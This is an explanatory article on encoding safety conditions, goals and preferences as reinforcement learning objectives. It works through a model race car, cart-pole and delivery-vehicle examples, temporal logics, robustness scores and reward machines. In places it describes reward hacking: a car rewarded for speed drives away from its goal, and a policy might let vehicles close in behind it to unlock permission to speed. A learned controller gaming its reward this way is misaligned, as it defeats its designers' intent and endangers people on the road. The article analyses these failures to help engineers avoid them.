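# Encoding safety constraints, goals and preferences as reinforcement learning objectives

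## What must a learning controller be told, and why is one number a problem?

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, through trial and error, to make a sequence of decisions. Engineers use them to train controllers, the programs that steer cars or keep legged robots upright, when the control rules are too hard to write by hand. The engineer supplies a number, the reward, that rates what happens at each moment. The learning algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

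A real controller has to meet many requirements of different kinds. A car must not hit anything, it must get where it is going, and its passengers would like a smooth ride. Researchers have proposed several competing ways to turn such a list into an objective that a learning algorithm can optimise.

### A race car as an example

In *HPRS*, a paper on deriving rewards from lists of requirements, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) trained a one-tenth-scale race car to drive round a closed track between walls. They trained the controller in a simulator, then ran it on real hardware in their laboratory.

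The car's *state* at any moment consists of its two position coordinates, heading, speed and rate of turning. An *action* is a command, in this case a target speed and a steering angle. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. On the real car, a small onboard computer ran the policy ten times a second, so one step lasts a tenth of a second. An *episode* is one run, which ends when the car finishes its lap, hits a wall or runs out of time. The *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in that run. Kevin Murphy's book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that control engineers use "controller" for the program and "plant" for the thing it acts on.

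The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next. But the five numbers above do not include the previous command, so you can't tell from them whether the controller has just jerked the steering. The real car also lacks direct access to all five. It has a laser scanner and a noisy estimate of its speed. To make up for the missing information, Berducci and colleagues fed the policy its three most recent observations and commands.

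The *reward* is one number per step. Suppose the car receives 1 on the step that completes the lap and 0 on every other step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number up to 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step it lies in the future. At γ = 1, all rewards count in full. For smaller values, *Reinforcement Learning* gives the rule of thumb that γ = 1 − 1/T corresponds to a horizon of about T steps. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.95 therefore gives a horizon of about two seconds, and γ = 0.99 gives about ten.

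The choice of γ matters on a real track. One of the laboratory's tracks is 21.25 m long, and a lap at a little over 2 m/s takes ten seconds, or a hundred steps. At the start line, the reward for finishing is worth about 37% of its full value with γ = 0.99, but only about 0.6% with γ = 0.95. At the lower γ, almost any small near-term reward, such as one for holding the wheel steady, would outweigh the reward for finishing the lap.

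The algorithm repeatedly runs the current policy, records what happened, estimates which actions led to higher returns, and adjusts the network to pick those actions more often. Because returns vary by chance, it tries to maximize the *expected* return, the average over many episodes. The requirements affect learning only through the reward. The same drop of 1 in the return could result from the car clipping a wall or from a rough ride.

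### Seven requirements that get in each other's way

Berducci and colleagues set the race car seven requirements:

1. It never touches a wall.
2. It completes one lap in bounded time.
3. It stays near the centre of the track.
4. It keeps above a minimum speed.
5. It keeps below a maximum speed.
6. It steers gently.
7. It changes its commands smoothly.

Each is reasonable, but on some tracks no car can meet all of them. For example, the minimum speed and the gentle steering can conflict. A limit on the steering angle fixes the tightest circle the car can drive. If the tyres do not slip, the circle's radius is roughly the distance between the axles divided by the tangent of the angle. For a model car with a third of a metre between its axles and a comfort limit of 10 degrees (round figures, for illustration), the radius is about 1.9 m. A bend that only has room for a circle of radius 1 m needs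 a steering angle of about 18 degrees. Stopping before the bend would break the minimum speed, so a car that respects both limits hits the wall.

Most people would agree that the car should steer harder for a moment and then go back to steering gently. Keeping off the walls is a *safety condition*, and Berducci and colleagues treat a single violation as spoiling the whole episode. Completing the lap is the *goal* (they say "target"), the reason the car is on the track. The other five requirements are *preferences* ("comfort" in their paper), which the car should meet as far as it can without endangering the wall requirement or the lap. A requirement's priority depends on its kind, not its place in the list. An earlier draft, *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021), listed the lap first and the walls second but still gave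 the walls the higher priority.

Some of the preferences affect more than comfort. In simulation, a policy can get round the track safely by switching its commands from one extreme to the other many times a second. Real motors cannot follow such commands, so smoothness partly determines whether the policy works outside the simulator. The three classes also leave conflicts between preferences unresolved. For example, they rank avoiding the wall above gentle steering, but they do not rank gentle steering against the minimum speed.

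### Why a single number is a problem

Berducci and colleagues name two difficulties in designing a reward for driving: combining many requirements into one number, and deciding how much each matters relative to the others.

Seven requirements is a short list. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, described how the self-driving car company nuTonomy specified its cars' behaviour. Its production software had about 15 rules, for a limited operating area. For complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including such rare cases as not scaring farm animals, they estimated about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. (Berducci and colleagues cite this work for "more than 200", which slightly overstates it.)

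The simplest way to turn the list of requirements into one number is to give the race car a point for each requirement it meets, but this can score a crash higher than a safe lap. A car that holds the centre line at a permitted speed, with gentle steering and smooth commands, and then hits the wall at the first sharp bend scores five out of seven. A car that completes the lap safely but strays from the centre line, drives too slowly and jerks its steering scores three, for avoiding the walls, finishing the lap and staying under the maximum speed.

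In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted the terms in published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and found that most papers added the terms together. The size of the collision penalty then acts as a weight, whether or not anyone intended it to. Other papers multiplied each term by an explicit weight, usually tuned by hand. The reviewers found no intuitive guidelines for setting these weights and noted that the best values may change with the situation.

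Better weights would fix the points system above, but whether a single number can always express what a designer wants is a more theoretical question. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single received number. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions under which it holds. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, by their result, a suitable reward exists if and only if the designer's preferences obey five axioms. Four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical axioms for choice under risk, and the fifth concerns timing.

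Completeness, one of the classical axioms, requires a judgement on every pair of outcomes. The designer of the race car would have to judge whether a well-centred lap with rough steering is better than, worse than or exactly as good as a badly centred lap with gentle steering. The designer cannot answer "no opinion", even though that may be the honest answer for many pairs.

Continuity is the axiom that causes trouble for safety. Suppose a designer ranks a smooth lap above a jerky lap, and a jerky lap above a crash. Continuity requires that some gamble between the smooth lap and the crash be exactly as good as a guaranteed jerky lap. With returns of 1 for the smooth lap, 0.9 for the jerky one and 0 for the crash, the break-even point is a 10% chance of crashing. If the return for a crash is −100 instead, the break-even chance falls to about 0.1%, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. So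 if a designer literally means that no gain in comfort justifies any added risk of a crash, no expected return can represent that preference exactly. How much this matters depends on whether the task offers comfort in exchange for such small risks, and many designers would accept a tiny risk if pressed.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) also showed, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, that for some tasks no reward works, whatever its scale, if it depends only on the current situation and not on the history. They gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and construct it when it does. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* recommends knowing what one gives up by writing a goal as a reward and staying open to other ways of stating objectives, such as constraints and logical formulas, but it does not call for abandoning rewards.

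Deciding how much each requirement matters is only partly a technical question. In one experiment by Censi and colleagues, a planning program had to steer a car past a stationary vehicle. When the team ranked clearance above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. When they reversed the two rules, it stayed in its lane and passed closer. Neither path is a mistake. Censi and colleagues consider only the top priority, human safety, to be settled. They want regulators, not engineers, to set the ranking of the rules on safety and liability after public debate.

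### Specification, training objective and evaluation measure

A *specification* states what the designer wants, which for the race car is the seven requirements and their order of priority. The *training objective* is the quantity that the learning algorithm maximises, such as the expected return under a particular reward. An *evaluation measure* is what people use to judge the finished policy. The three are easy to confuse, and many disagreements about rewards arise from a mismatch between two of them.

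Driving rewards often use speed as a stand-in for progress. In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a car can collect such a reward while driving away from its destination. Researchers call it reward hacking when the algorithm does well on its objective but the car fails its specification. The reviewers found no comprehensive method for catching such errors in a reward, except a manual procedure of eight sanity checks that is hard to apply to a task as complex as driving.

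A specification can also differ from what its designer intended. Berducci and colleagues describe their smoothness requirement as a limit on the change in the commands, but their printed formula, read literally, limits the size of the commands. An algorithm trained on that formula would learn to keep commands small rather than to change them gradually.

Returns from different rewards can't be compared directly because each reward has its own scale, so evaluation needs a separate measure. Berducci and colleagues scored every test episode with a formula that was not used in training. An episode earns 1 point if the car meets its safety conditions, half a point if it reaches its goal, and up to a quarter of a point for the share of time in which it meets its preferences. An unsafe episode can score at most 0.75, which is below the minimum of 1 for a safe episode, so reaching the goal and meeting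 preferences can't make up for a safety violation within a single episode.

Averaging the scores across episodes removes that protection. A policy that never crashes, never finishes the lap, and meets its preferences 90% of the time scores 1.225 in every episode. Another policy also averages 1.225, although it crashes before the finish in one episode out of four. It completes a safe lap in the other three and meets its preferences 40% of the time throughout.

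Separate success rates are more informative, as the race car results show. Policies trained on a hand-designed reward completed a safe lap in 74% of test episodes, and those trained on the reward that Berducci and colleagues derived from the seven requirements did so in 73%. But policies trained on the hand-designed reward broke the safety condition in 26% of episodes, compared with 3% for the derived reward. In most of the derived reward's failures, the car stayed off the walls but did not finish the lap.

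## How is a requirement sorted into safety condition, goal or preference?

In Berducci and colleagues' specification language, the designer sorts requirements while writing them. Each requirement combines a test on the state with one of four operators, and the operator determines whether the requirement is a safety condition, a goal or a preference. The test is a *predicate* p of the form f(s) ≥ 0, where s is the state. For example, to keep a car at least half a metre from the wall, the designer sets f(s) to the distance to the nearest wall minus 0.5 m.

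### The four operators

Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, spell out when a finite episode satisfies each kind of requirement:

- An episode satisfies *ensure p* if p holds in every state.
- It satisfies *achieve p* if p holds in at least one state.
- It satisfies *conquer p* if, from some state onward, p holds until the end.
- It satisfies *encourage p* whatever happens.

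Safety conditions use "ensure", goals use "achieve" or "conquer", and preferences use "encourage". Preferences are treated as secondary, so nothing can violate a requirement to "encourage p". For example, a jerky lap still counts as a completed lap. It differs from a smooth one in its score, which is the share of states in which p holds.

For example, a robot has to park in a bay, and the condition being checked is "the robot is in the bay". In a six-state episode, the robot is out, in, in, out, in, in. The episode satisfies "achieve" and also "conquer", since the robot stays in the bay from the fifth state on. It violates "ensure", and its score under "encourage" is four out of six, or 67%. In another six-state episode, the robot starts in the bay and rolls out only in the last state. This episode scores higher under "encourage", at 83%, but fails "conquer".

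On a finite episode, "conquer p" depends only on whether p holds in the last state. A robot that reaches the bay at the very end satisfies it just as well as one that has been parked there for an hour. Berducci and colleagues address this by giving a reward of 1 for every state in which the goal's predicate holds, so that arriving earlier yields more reward.

The default order puts safety conditions first, then the goal, then preferences, but it doesn't rank safety conditions against each other or preferences against each other. Suppose a designer has written both avoiding pedestrians and avoiding walls as "ensure". If a car can only avoid a pedestrian by hitting a wall, the order gives no reason to choose the wall.

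Berducci and colleagues turn the order into a rank for whole episodes:

rank = 8 − 4S − 2G − P

Here S, G and P are 1 if the episode satisfies all its safety conditions, its goal and all its preferences respectively, and 0 otherwise. Rank 1 is the best. They describe rank 8 as the result of violating everything, but their definitions make it impossible, because every episode satisfies "encourage" and so P is always 1. Only ranks 1, 3, 5 and 7 are possible, and a smooth lap and a jerky lap both get rank 1.

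The language also allows only one goal per task, to keep the objective unambiguous. If a delivery robot has two parcels, the designer can write the goal as one predicate, "both parcels are delivered", as long as the state records which parcels the robot has dropped off. Otherwise one delivery has to become a preference, and the robot can leave that parcel on board and still count as successful.

### Safety and liveness

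The distinction between "always" and "eventually" comes from research on computer programs. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) separated two types of claim that a programmer has to prove: *safety* properties, that something will not happen, and *liveness* properties, that something must happen. In one of his examples, a producer process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer process takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one, which would hold even if neither process did anything.

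*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalised the distinction between safety and liveness, treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If a run violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of states. The paper proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "stay in the right-hand lane until you reach the exit" combines the safety property "never leave the lane before the exit" with the liveness property "reach the exit eventually".

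On infinite runs, "ensure p" is a safety property, while "achieve p" and "conquer p" are liveness properties if p is possible. But Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety covers more than "ensure". For example, they count "the value of x differs in any two successive states" as a safety property, although it compares two states. A limit on how much the race car's commands may change from one step to the next is also a safety property in this sense, but "ensure" can express it only if the state includes the previous command. Berducci and colleagues class this limit as a preference, their lowest class, even though it is technically a safety property.

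The technical definition of a safety property has nothing to do with harm or importance. For example, serving requests in the order they arrive is one of Alpern and Schneider's safety properties. Looking back on his 1977 paper, Lamport described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. A program that violates either kind of property is incorrect, and neither kind outranks the other.

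Adding a deadline can turn a requirement into a safety property in the technical sense, even if it has little to do with safety in the everyday sense. "The car arrives eventually" is a liveness property, because no test drive, however long, could refute it. "The car arrives within ten minutes" is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because once ten minutes have passed without an arrival, nothing that happens later can satisfy the requirement. Since every training episode has a time limit, any goal that the car must reach before the episode ends is also a safety property.

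Arriving on time is a goal, while not crashing is a safety condition. Berducci and colleagues required their race car to complete a lap "in bounded time" and called this the goal. Requirements engineers make the same choice. Matulevičius (2005), in *KAOS Construct Analysis using the UEML Approach Template*, defines an "achieve" goal as a condition that should hold in some future state, which may be bounded.

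Software also differs from machines in what happens when the controller does nothing. According to the programming newsletter Computer Things, a system that just sits there satisfies all safety properties. This is nearly true of a parked car, but a machine that is moving or balancing must act to meet its safety conditions. A legged robot falls over if it sends no commands to its motors, and a car at speed leaves the road if it does not steer.

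### Types and priorities in requirements engineering

In requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system is for before it is built, "goal" covers any objective of the system, including what reinforcement learning researchers would call a constraint. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001), by Axel van Lamsweerde, reviews a classification of goals that he published with Anne Dardenne and Stephen Fickas in 1993. "Achieve" goals require a condition to hold at some future point, and "maintain" goals require it to hold permanently. "Cease" and "avoid" goals are their respective negative counterparts. "Optimise" goals favour behaviours that do better than others on some soft property.

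The older scheme clearly resembles the four operators, but it has two features they lack. First, a "maintain" goal holds permanently *unless some other property holds*, so exceptions are part of the definition. Second, priority is a separate attribute, so a designer can mark a goal of any type as mandatory or as optional to some degree.

John Mylopoulos and colleagues introduced *soft goals* in 1992 for objectives that a system cannot meet in a clear-cut way. Van Lamsweerde, in *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options*, gives the example of a meeting-scheduling program that should reduce the organiser's workload. Engineers cannot say outright that a design reduces the workload, only that it does so more than another design, so they use soft goals to choose between options. Van Lamsweerde warns against equating "soft" with "non-functional", the usual label for qualities such as security.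 Confidentiality is non-functional but not soft, because a system either discloses confidential information or does not.

By this standard, the race car's preferences are not soft goals, because a condition such as "the steering angle is below 10 degrees" is true or false in every state. The soft goal is a comfortable ride, and the angle limit is a measurable stand-in for it. Someone still has to decide whether 10 degrees is the right limit and whether passengers mind one violent swerve more than a hundred slight ones. A score based on the share of time spent below the limit penalizes the one violent swerve less.

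### Form and force

Classifying a requirement as a safety condition, a goal or a preference involves two separate questions. The first is about its *form* over time, which is whether the condition should hold always, at some point, or as often as possible. The second is about its *force*, which is whether the controller may ever break it, and for the sake of what. Van Lamsweerde's scheme records form as type and force as priority, while choosing one of the four operators determines both together.

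The following table crosses the two, with examples from driving and delivery.

| Form | The controller may never break it | The controller may break it for something more important |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Keep off the walls | Stay below the speed limit |
| At some point | Deliver the medicine | Pick up an extra parcel on the way |
| As often as possible | Stay in lane for at least 95% of the trip | Steer gently |

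"Ensure" covers the top left cell and "encourage" the bottom right. "Achieve" and "conquer" fall between the two cells of the middle row, because the controller may give up the goal only for safety. A requirement from any other cell has to be written with an operator that has either the wrong form or the wrong force.

Many requirements belong in those other cells, partly because people write "always" and "never" more often than they mean them. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000) observed that requirements engineering often produces goals and requirements that are too ideal, and that the system will probably fail to satisfy some of them from time to time.

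**A speed limit** has the form "always", yet most people would want a car to exceed it briefly if that were the only way to escape a collision. Suppose the designer writes "ensure speed ≤ limit". A car that speeds up to avoid a skidding lorry then violates a safety condition, and so does a car that stays put and gets hit. Both episodes fail in the same class, so the order does not rank the escape higher.

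Berducci and colleagues write the race car's speed limits as preferences ("encourage") instead. The car may now speed to avoid a crash, but it may also speed to finish on time, because the goal outranks every preference. Under their evaluation formula, finishing the lap earns 0.5 points and the five preferences share 0.25, so driving too fast for the whole lap loses only 0.05. That trade-off is sensible on a race track, but on a public road it would reward breaking the law to save time.

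A "maintain" goal with an exception comes closer: keep below the limit unless a collision is otherwise unavoidable. The exception is hard to encode because "otherwise unavoidable" is a prediction about what every possible manoeuvre would lead to, and no sensor measures it. A designer could substitute a test such as "a vehicle behind will hit the car within 1.5 seconds at current speeds". But a learning algorithm will use any exception that raises the return, and a policy might learn to let vehicles come close behind it so that it is allowed to speed.

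Published driving rewards are little help in sorting requirements. Abouelazm and colleagues found no work in their review that strictly enforces speed limits. The papers penalise speeding according to how far the car exceeds the limit. The reviewers also list the lack of any mechanism for relaxing rules as a common weakness.

A truck has broken down in a lane bounded by a solid line, and the car behind it can either wait or pass safely by crossing the line. If staying in the lane is a safety condition ("ensure the car stays in its lane"), the car waits until time runs out, which is safe but doesn't get it past the truck. If it is a preference ("encourage" instead of "ensure"), the car crosses the line.

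Here the rule against crossing the line conflicts with the goal, whereas the speed limit conflicted with safety. Few people would object if the car crossed the line to pass a breakdown, but many would object if it did so to overtake a slow queue. The default order treats the two cases alike if waiting would make the car miss its time limit. So how strongly a requirement should bind depends on what the car gains by breaking it and on the circumstances. An exception for stationary vehicles would not solve this, because it would also let the car cross the line to pass a truck waiting at a red light. Ranking individual rules, as rulebooks do, gives the designer finer control than three classes, but a ranking alone does not distinguish a breakdown from a traffic jam either.

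In another task, Berducci and colleagues had a car follow a leading vehicle. Not hitting the leader was a safety condition, while keeping the gap within a comfortable range was only a preference. This division works if the gap is large enough for the car to react. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), can brake equally hard, and the follower starts braking one second after the leader. The follower covers 25 m in that second, so it will hit the leader if the gap is under 25 m and the leader brakes to a stop.

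At a gap of 20 m, the outcome therefore depends on the leader, well before any contact. Alpern and Schneider's definition does not capture this, because it considers every conceivable continuation, including ones in which a car stops instantly. Under their definition, the run becomes irreparable only at impact. A designer who wants to prevent the collision needs an earlier boundary that accounts for braking and reaction time.

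A designer can write two requirements for the gap between a car and the one ahead. The first uses "ensure" to keep the gap longer than the distance needed to stop, and the second uses "encourage" to keep it in the comfortable range above that. The designer still has to decide how hard the car ahead might brake. Assuming the hardest possible braking will make the car leave gaps that other drivers fill.

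Berducci and Grosu use this two-level pattern in a simulated balancing task. A cart with a pole standing on it must move along a track to a target area. An obstacle hangs too low over the track for an upright pole to clear, so the cart has to let the pole lean, pass underneath, and recover before the pole falls.

The cart-pole specification has three safety conditions: the pole never falls, it never touches the obstacle, and the cart never leaves the track. The goal is to "conquer" the target position. The only preference is to keep the pole within a comfortably small angle. The specification therefore limits the angle twice, with a wide limit under "ensure" that defines falling and a narrow one under "encourage".

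The comfort limit and the falling limit both affect whether the cart can reach the target safely. If the pole is 1 m long and the obstacle's lower edge is 0.8 m above the pivot, the pole must lean at least 37 degrees to fit underneath. When staying below 12 degrees is a preference, the cart exceeds that limit briefly and continues. If the designer had written "ensure the angle stays below 12 degrees", no policy could reach the target without a safety violation. A falling limit of 30 degrees would have the same effect.

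A designer cannot tell from the operators whether the safety conditions and the goal are compatible. That depends on the obstacle, the pole and the strength of the motor. Berducci and Grosu note that if the obstacle is too large, or the cart pushes too weakly after passing it, the cart may be unable to reach the target without dropping the pole. A designer who moves a requirement up to "ensure" as a precaution may make the task impossible, and would see only a policy that fails to learn.

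### Sorting by subject

Abouelazm and colleagues sort the terms in driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They separate traffic rules from safety because laws can change with the situation. The scheme makes omissions easy to spot. For example, nine of the papers they cite have no comfort term.

The same quantity can belong to more than one category. The reviewers cite one paper's use of *headway*, a measure of the gap to the vehicle in front, under all three of safety, comfort and traffic rules. Some rewards use speed as a stand-in for progress and others penalise it above the legal limit, while the reviewers count driving at the proper speed as part of safe driving. Two papers penalise hard braking for comfort, though the reviewers point out that this may conflict with safety.

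A subject heading also doesn't show what form a requirement takes or how strictly it applies. "Traffic rules" includes the duty to give way, which a car should hardly ever breach, and the ban on crossing a solid line, which it sometimes should. The reviewers looked for industry standards to settle the definitions and found none suited to rewards. Two road-vehicle standards, ISO 26262 and SOTIF, deal with safety, but neither defines it in a way a designer could turn into a reward.

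### How often may a safety condition fail?

"Ensure p" determines whether a single episode is safe, but it doesn't specify how many unsafe episodes a designer will accept. For a learned controller in an uncertain world, that number can rarely be zero.

Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, write the category into the requirement itself. They adopt the distinction between "maintain", "achieve" and "optimise" goals, treat the return as the "optimise" goal, and attach two numbers to each safety constraint. The first is the minimum probability with which the condition must hold throughout an episode. The second is how confident the tests must make us that the policy reaches this probability.

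They compute the confidence with Bayesian statistics, initially assuming that every success probability is equally likely. If a policy completes n test episodes without a violation, the confidence that its true success probability exceeds q is 1 − qⁿ⁺¹. To be 95% confident of a 99% success rate, a tester needs 298 consecutive episodes without a violation. For a success rate of 100%, the formula gives zero confidence for any n, so testing cannot establish that a policy will never commit a violation.

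Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) arrive at similar numbers through safety engineering in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Teams use their method, AMLAS-RL, to build a documented argument that a learned component is safe. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole system, work out what the system must do to be safe, and allocate some of those requirements to the learned component. They design a reward only after these steps.

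Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a destination before its energy runs out. On the way there are eight zones that might damage its cargo and one obstacle. The team gave the learned controller three safety requirements:

- It reaches the destination with energy to spare with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

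Imrie and colleagues treat reaching the destination as a safety requirement, whereas Berducci and colleagues would call it the goal. Imrie and colleagues instead separate requirements that conflict with the task from those that do not. Avoiding the zones and the obstacle can conflict with reaching the destination, so they flag both for the engineers who design the reward. This early warning is useful because the agent will violate the conflicting requirements if the reward is badly balanced. The figures 0.6, 20 and 0.1 come from domain knowledge and a hazard analysis, and AMLAS-RL assumes that they are correct.

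In 1,000 test runs, the trained vehicle reached its destination 60.2% of the time, collided in about 7.6% of runs, and spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones. The team judged that these results met all three requirements, but two of those judgments are weaker than they look.

Belzner and Wirsing's method gives only about 55% confidence that the true success rate is above 60% after 602 successes in 1,000 runs. The requirement limits the vehicle to 20 steps in unsafe zones on every mission, but the team tested it against the average, which was 15.9 steps. That average does not show that each mission stayed within the limit. If the vehicle spent 5 steps in unsafe zones on four missions out of five and 60 steps on the fifth, the average would be 16, even though one mission in five reached three times the limit.

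A separate verification team then ran 250 tests in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. The vehicle's success rate fell to 57.6% and its average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so it failed both requirements even on the lenient reading. Its collision rate, 7.6%, was still within the limit. Imrie and colleagues advised revising the training and test plans.

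## Which formal languages express each kind of requirement?

"Ensure", "achieve", "conquer" and "encourage" each apply to one test on the state. A designer can't directly use them to express an order of events, a deadline in seconds or an exception, which are all common in traffic law. Engineers who need to express these usually use *temporal logic*, a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. In *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues review how researchers have extended these languages from computer programs and digital circuits to cars.

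### Three temporal logics

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) starts from labels that are true or false at each step, such as "the car is clear of the wall". The designer joins labels with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and adds operators for time:

- *always p*: p holds at every step from now on.
- *eventually p*: p holds at some step, now or later.
- *p until q*: q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it.
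- *next p*: p holds at the following step.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has the operators *always*, *eventually*, *until* and *next*, which papers abbreviate as G, F, U and X. In LTL, "ensure p" becomes *always p*, "achieve p" becomes *eventually p*, and "conquer p" becomes *eventually always p*, but "encourage p" has no counterpart.

Operators can be nested, as in Mehdipour and colleagues' example *always (pedestrian on the road implies (slow down until pedestrian on the sidewalk))*. "Until" requires its second part to happen, so the car would violate this formula if the pedestrian never left the road, however slowly the car drove. A variant called "weak until" removes that requirement.

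The original LTL describes infinite runs. Training episodes end, so many researchers use LTL over finite traces (LTLf), which has the same symbols but sometimes gives a formula a different meaning. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026), a paper on translating English into LTLf, gives an example. Its formula requires p at the first step and, whenever p holds, "not p" one step later and p two steps later. An infinite run satisfies the formula if p holds at every other step, starting with the first. No finite run can satisfy it, because the last p would need another p two steps later.

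LTL can express the order of events but not their timing in seconds. *Metric temporal logic* (MTL) adds time limits to the operators, so *eventually[0,60] p* means that p holds at some point within 60 seconds. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) keeps the time limits and replaces the labels with tests on real numbers, such as d − 0.5 ≥ 0, where d is the distance to a wall in metres.

The table below shows three tasks in each language. p is the distance the race car has driven along its 21.25 m track, and dA, dB and dC are a robot's distances to three places. The robot has reached a place when it is within 1 m.

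| Task | LTL | MTL | STL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at least 0.5 m from the wall | always clear | always[0,60] clear | always[0,60] (d − 0.5 ≥ 0) |
| Complete the lap | eventually lap | eventually[0,60] lap | eventually[0,60] (p − 21.25 ≥ 0) |
| Reach A, then B, avoiding C | eventually (a and eventually b) and always not c | eventually[0,30] (a and eventually[0,30] b) and always[0,60] not c | eventually[0,30] (1 − dA ≥ 0 and eventually[0,30] (1 − dB ≥ 0)) and always[0,60] not (1 − dC ≥ 0) |

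All three languages can express all three tasks, but with LTL and MTL, whoever programs the label "clear" must build the half-metre distance into it. LTL can express a deadline by counting steps with "next" operators. At ten steps a second, a one-minute deadline would take about 600 "next" operators.

The formula in the last row, *eventually (a and eventually b)*, also allows a robot to visit B, then A, then B again. If "then" means that the robot must not visit B until it has been to A, the designer must add *not b until a*. Saha and colleagues found that two collections of test sentences for translation programs consistently used the looser reading, even for instructions that begin with "first". They argue that a writer who includes "first" probably means the strict one.

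### Robustness: by how much does a trajectory pass?

STL tests compare numbers, so a designer can ask by how much a trajectory satisfies a formula as well as whether it does. The *robustness* is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The calculation works from the inside of the formula outwards. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, set out the standard rules:

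- A test f(s) ≥ 0 has robustness f(s) at the current step.
- "Not" flips the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of its two parts, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- For "φ until ψ", pick a step in the interval. Take the smallest of ψ's value at that step and φ's values at all earlier steps. Do this for every step in the interval and keep the largest result.

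As an example, take the last five steps of a lap. The car drives at 2 m/s and so covers 0.2 m per step.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall distance d (m) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| d − 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Lap progress p (m) | 20.60 | 20.80 | 21.00 | 21.20 | 21.40 |
| p − 21.25 | −0.65 | −0.45 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

"Always stay 0.5 m from the wall" has robustness 0.10, the smallest number in its row. "Eventually complete the lap" has robustness 0.15, the largest in its row. Joining the two with "and" gives the smaller value, 0.10.

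The robustness of "stay clear until the lap is complete" is the largest of the candidate values, one for each step. At steps 0 to 3 the lap is unfinished, so the candidates are −0.65, −0.45, −0.25 and −0.05. At step 4, the candidate is the smallest of 0.15 and the four earlier wall values, which is 0.10. The robustness is therefore 0.10.

The 0.10 means that even if the laser scanner had overstated every wall distance by 9 cm, the car would still have stayed at least half a metre from the walls.

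But the number also discards a lot of information. A car that stayed exactly 0.6 m from the wall at all five steps would get the same 0.10 as this one, which came that close only once. The score also depends on the units. If the designer measured progress in laps instead of metres, the finishing margin of 0.15 m would become about 0.007 laps. The combined robustness would then be 0.007, determined by the finishing margin instead of the distance from the wall. Zeng and colleagues divide each test by a typical size for its quantity, which leaves the sign unchanged. Someone still has to choose these sizes, which work much like weights.

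Robustness also depends on the past. At step 4 the car is 0.35 m above its limit, but "always" still has robustness 0.10 because of what happened at step 2, which the current state doesn't record. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that this breaks the assumption in standard learning algorithms that the reward can be computed from the current state. One remedy is to add the past states to the current one. For a one-minute formula on the race car, that means 600 states of five numbers each.

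### Automata as memory

Most of those 3,000 numbers are irrelevant. A robot that has to reach A, then B, while avoiding C on the way, only needs to know which stage of the task it is in:

- *Start*: it moves to *halfway* on reaching A, and to *failed* on entering C.
- *Halfway*: it moves to *done* on reaching B, and to *failed* on entering C.
- *Done* and *failed*: it stays there.

This is a *finite automaton*, a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them. Software can build one directly from a formula. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng) builds one this way for a robot on a grid that must collect an orange and a blue flag in either order without touching a yellow one. The automaton has five stages: no flag, only orange, only blue, both, and a trap for touching yellow.

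The learning program then gives the policy the robot's position and stage. On the same square, the robot can head for the blue flag if it has the orange one, and for the orange flag if it has the blue one. A policy given only the position would have to treat the two situations alike.

A *reward machine* is an automaton that also outputs rewards. For example, it might give a reward of 1 on the move from *halfway* to *done* and 0 otherwise. The reward depends on what the robot did earlier, but the program can calculate it from the current position and stage. This avoids the limit that Abel and colleagues proved for rewards that ignore history, at least for tasks with a finite number of stages. According to Kwon and colleagues, a 2019 paper by Camacho and others showed that programs can translate LTL formulas into reward machines.

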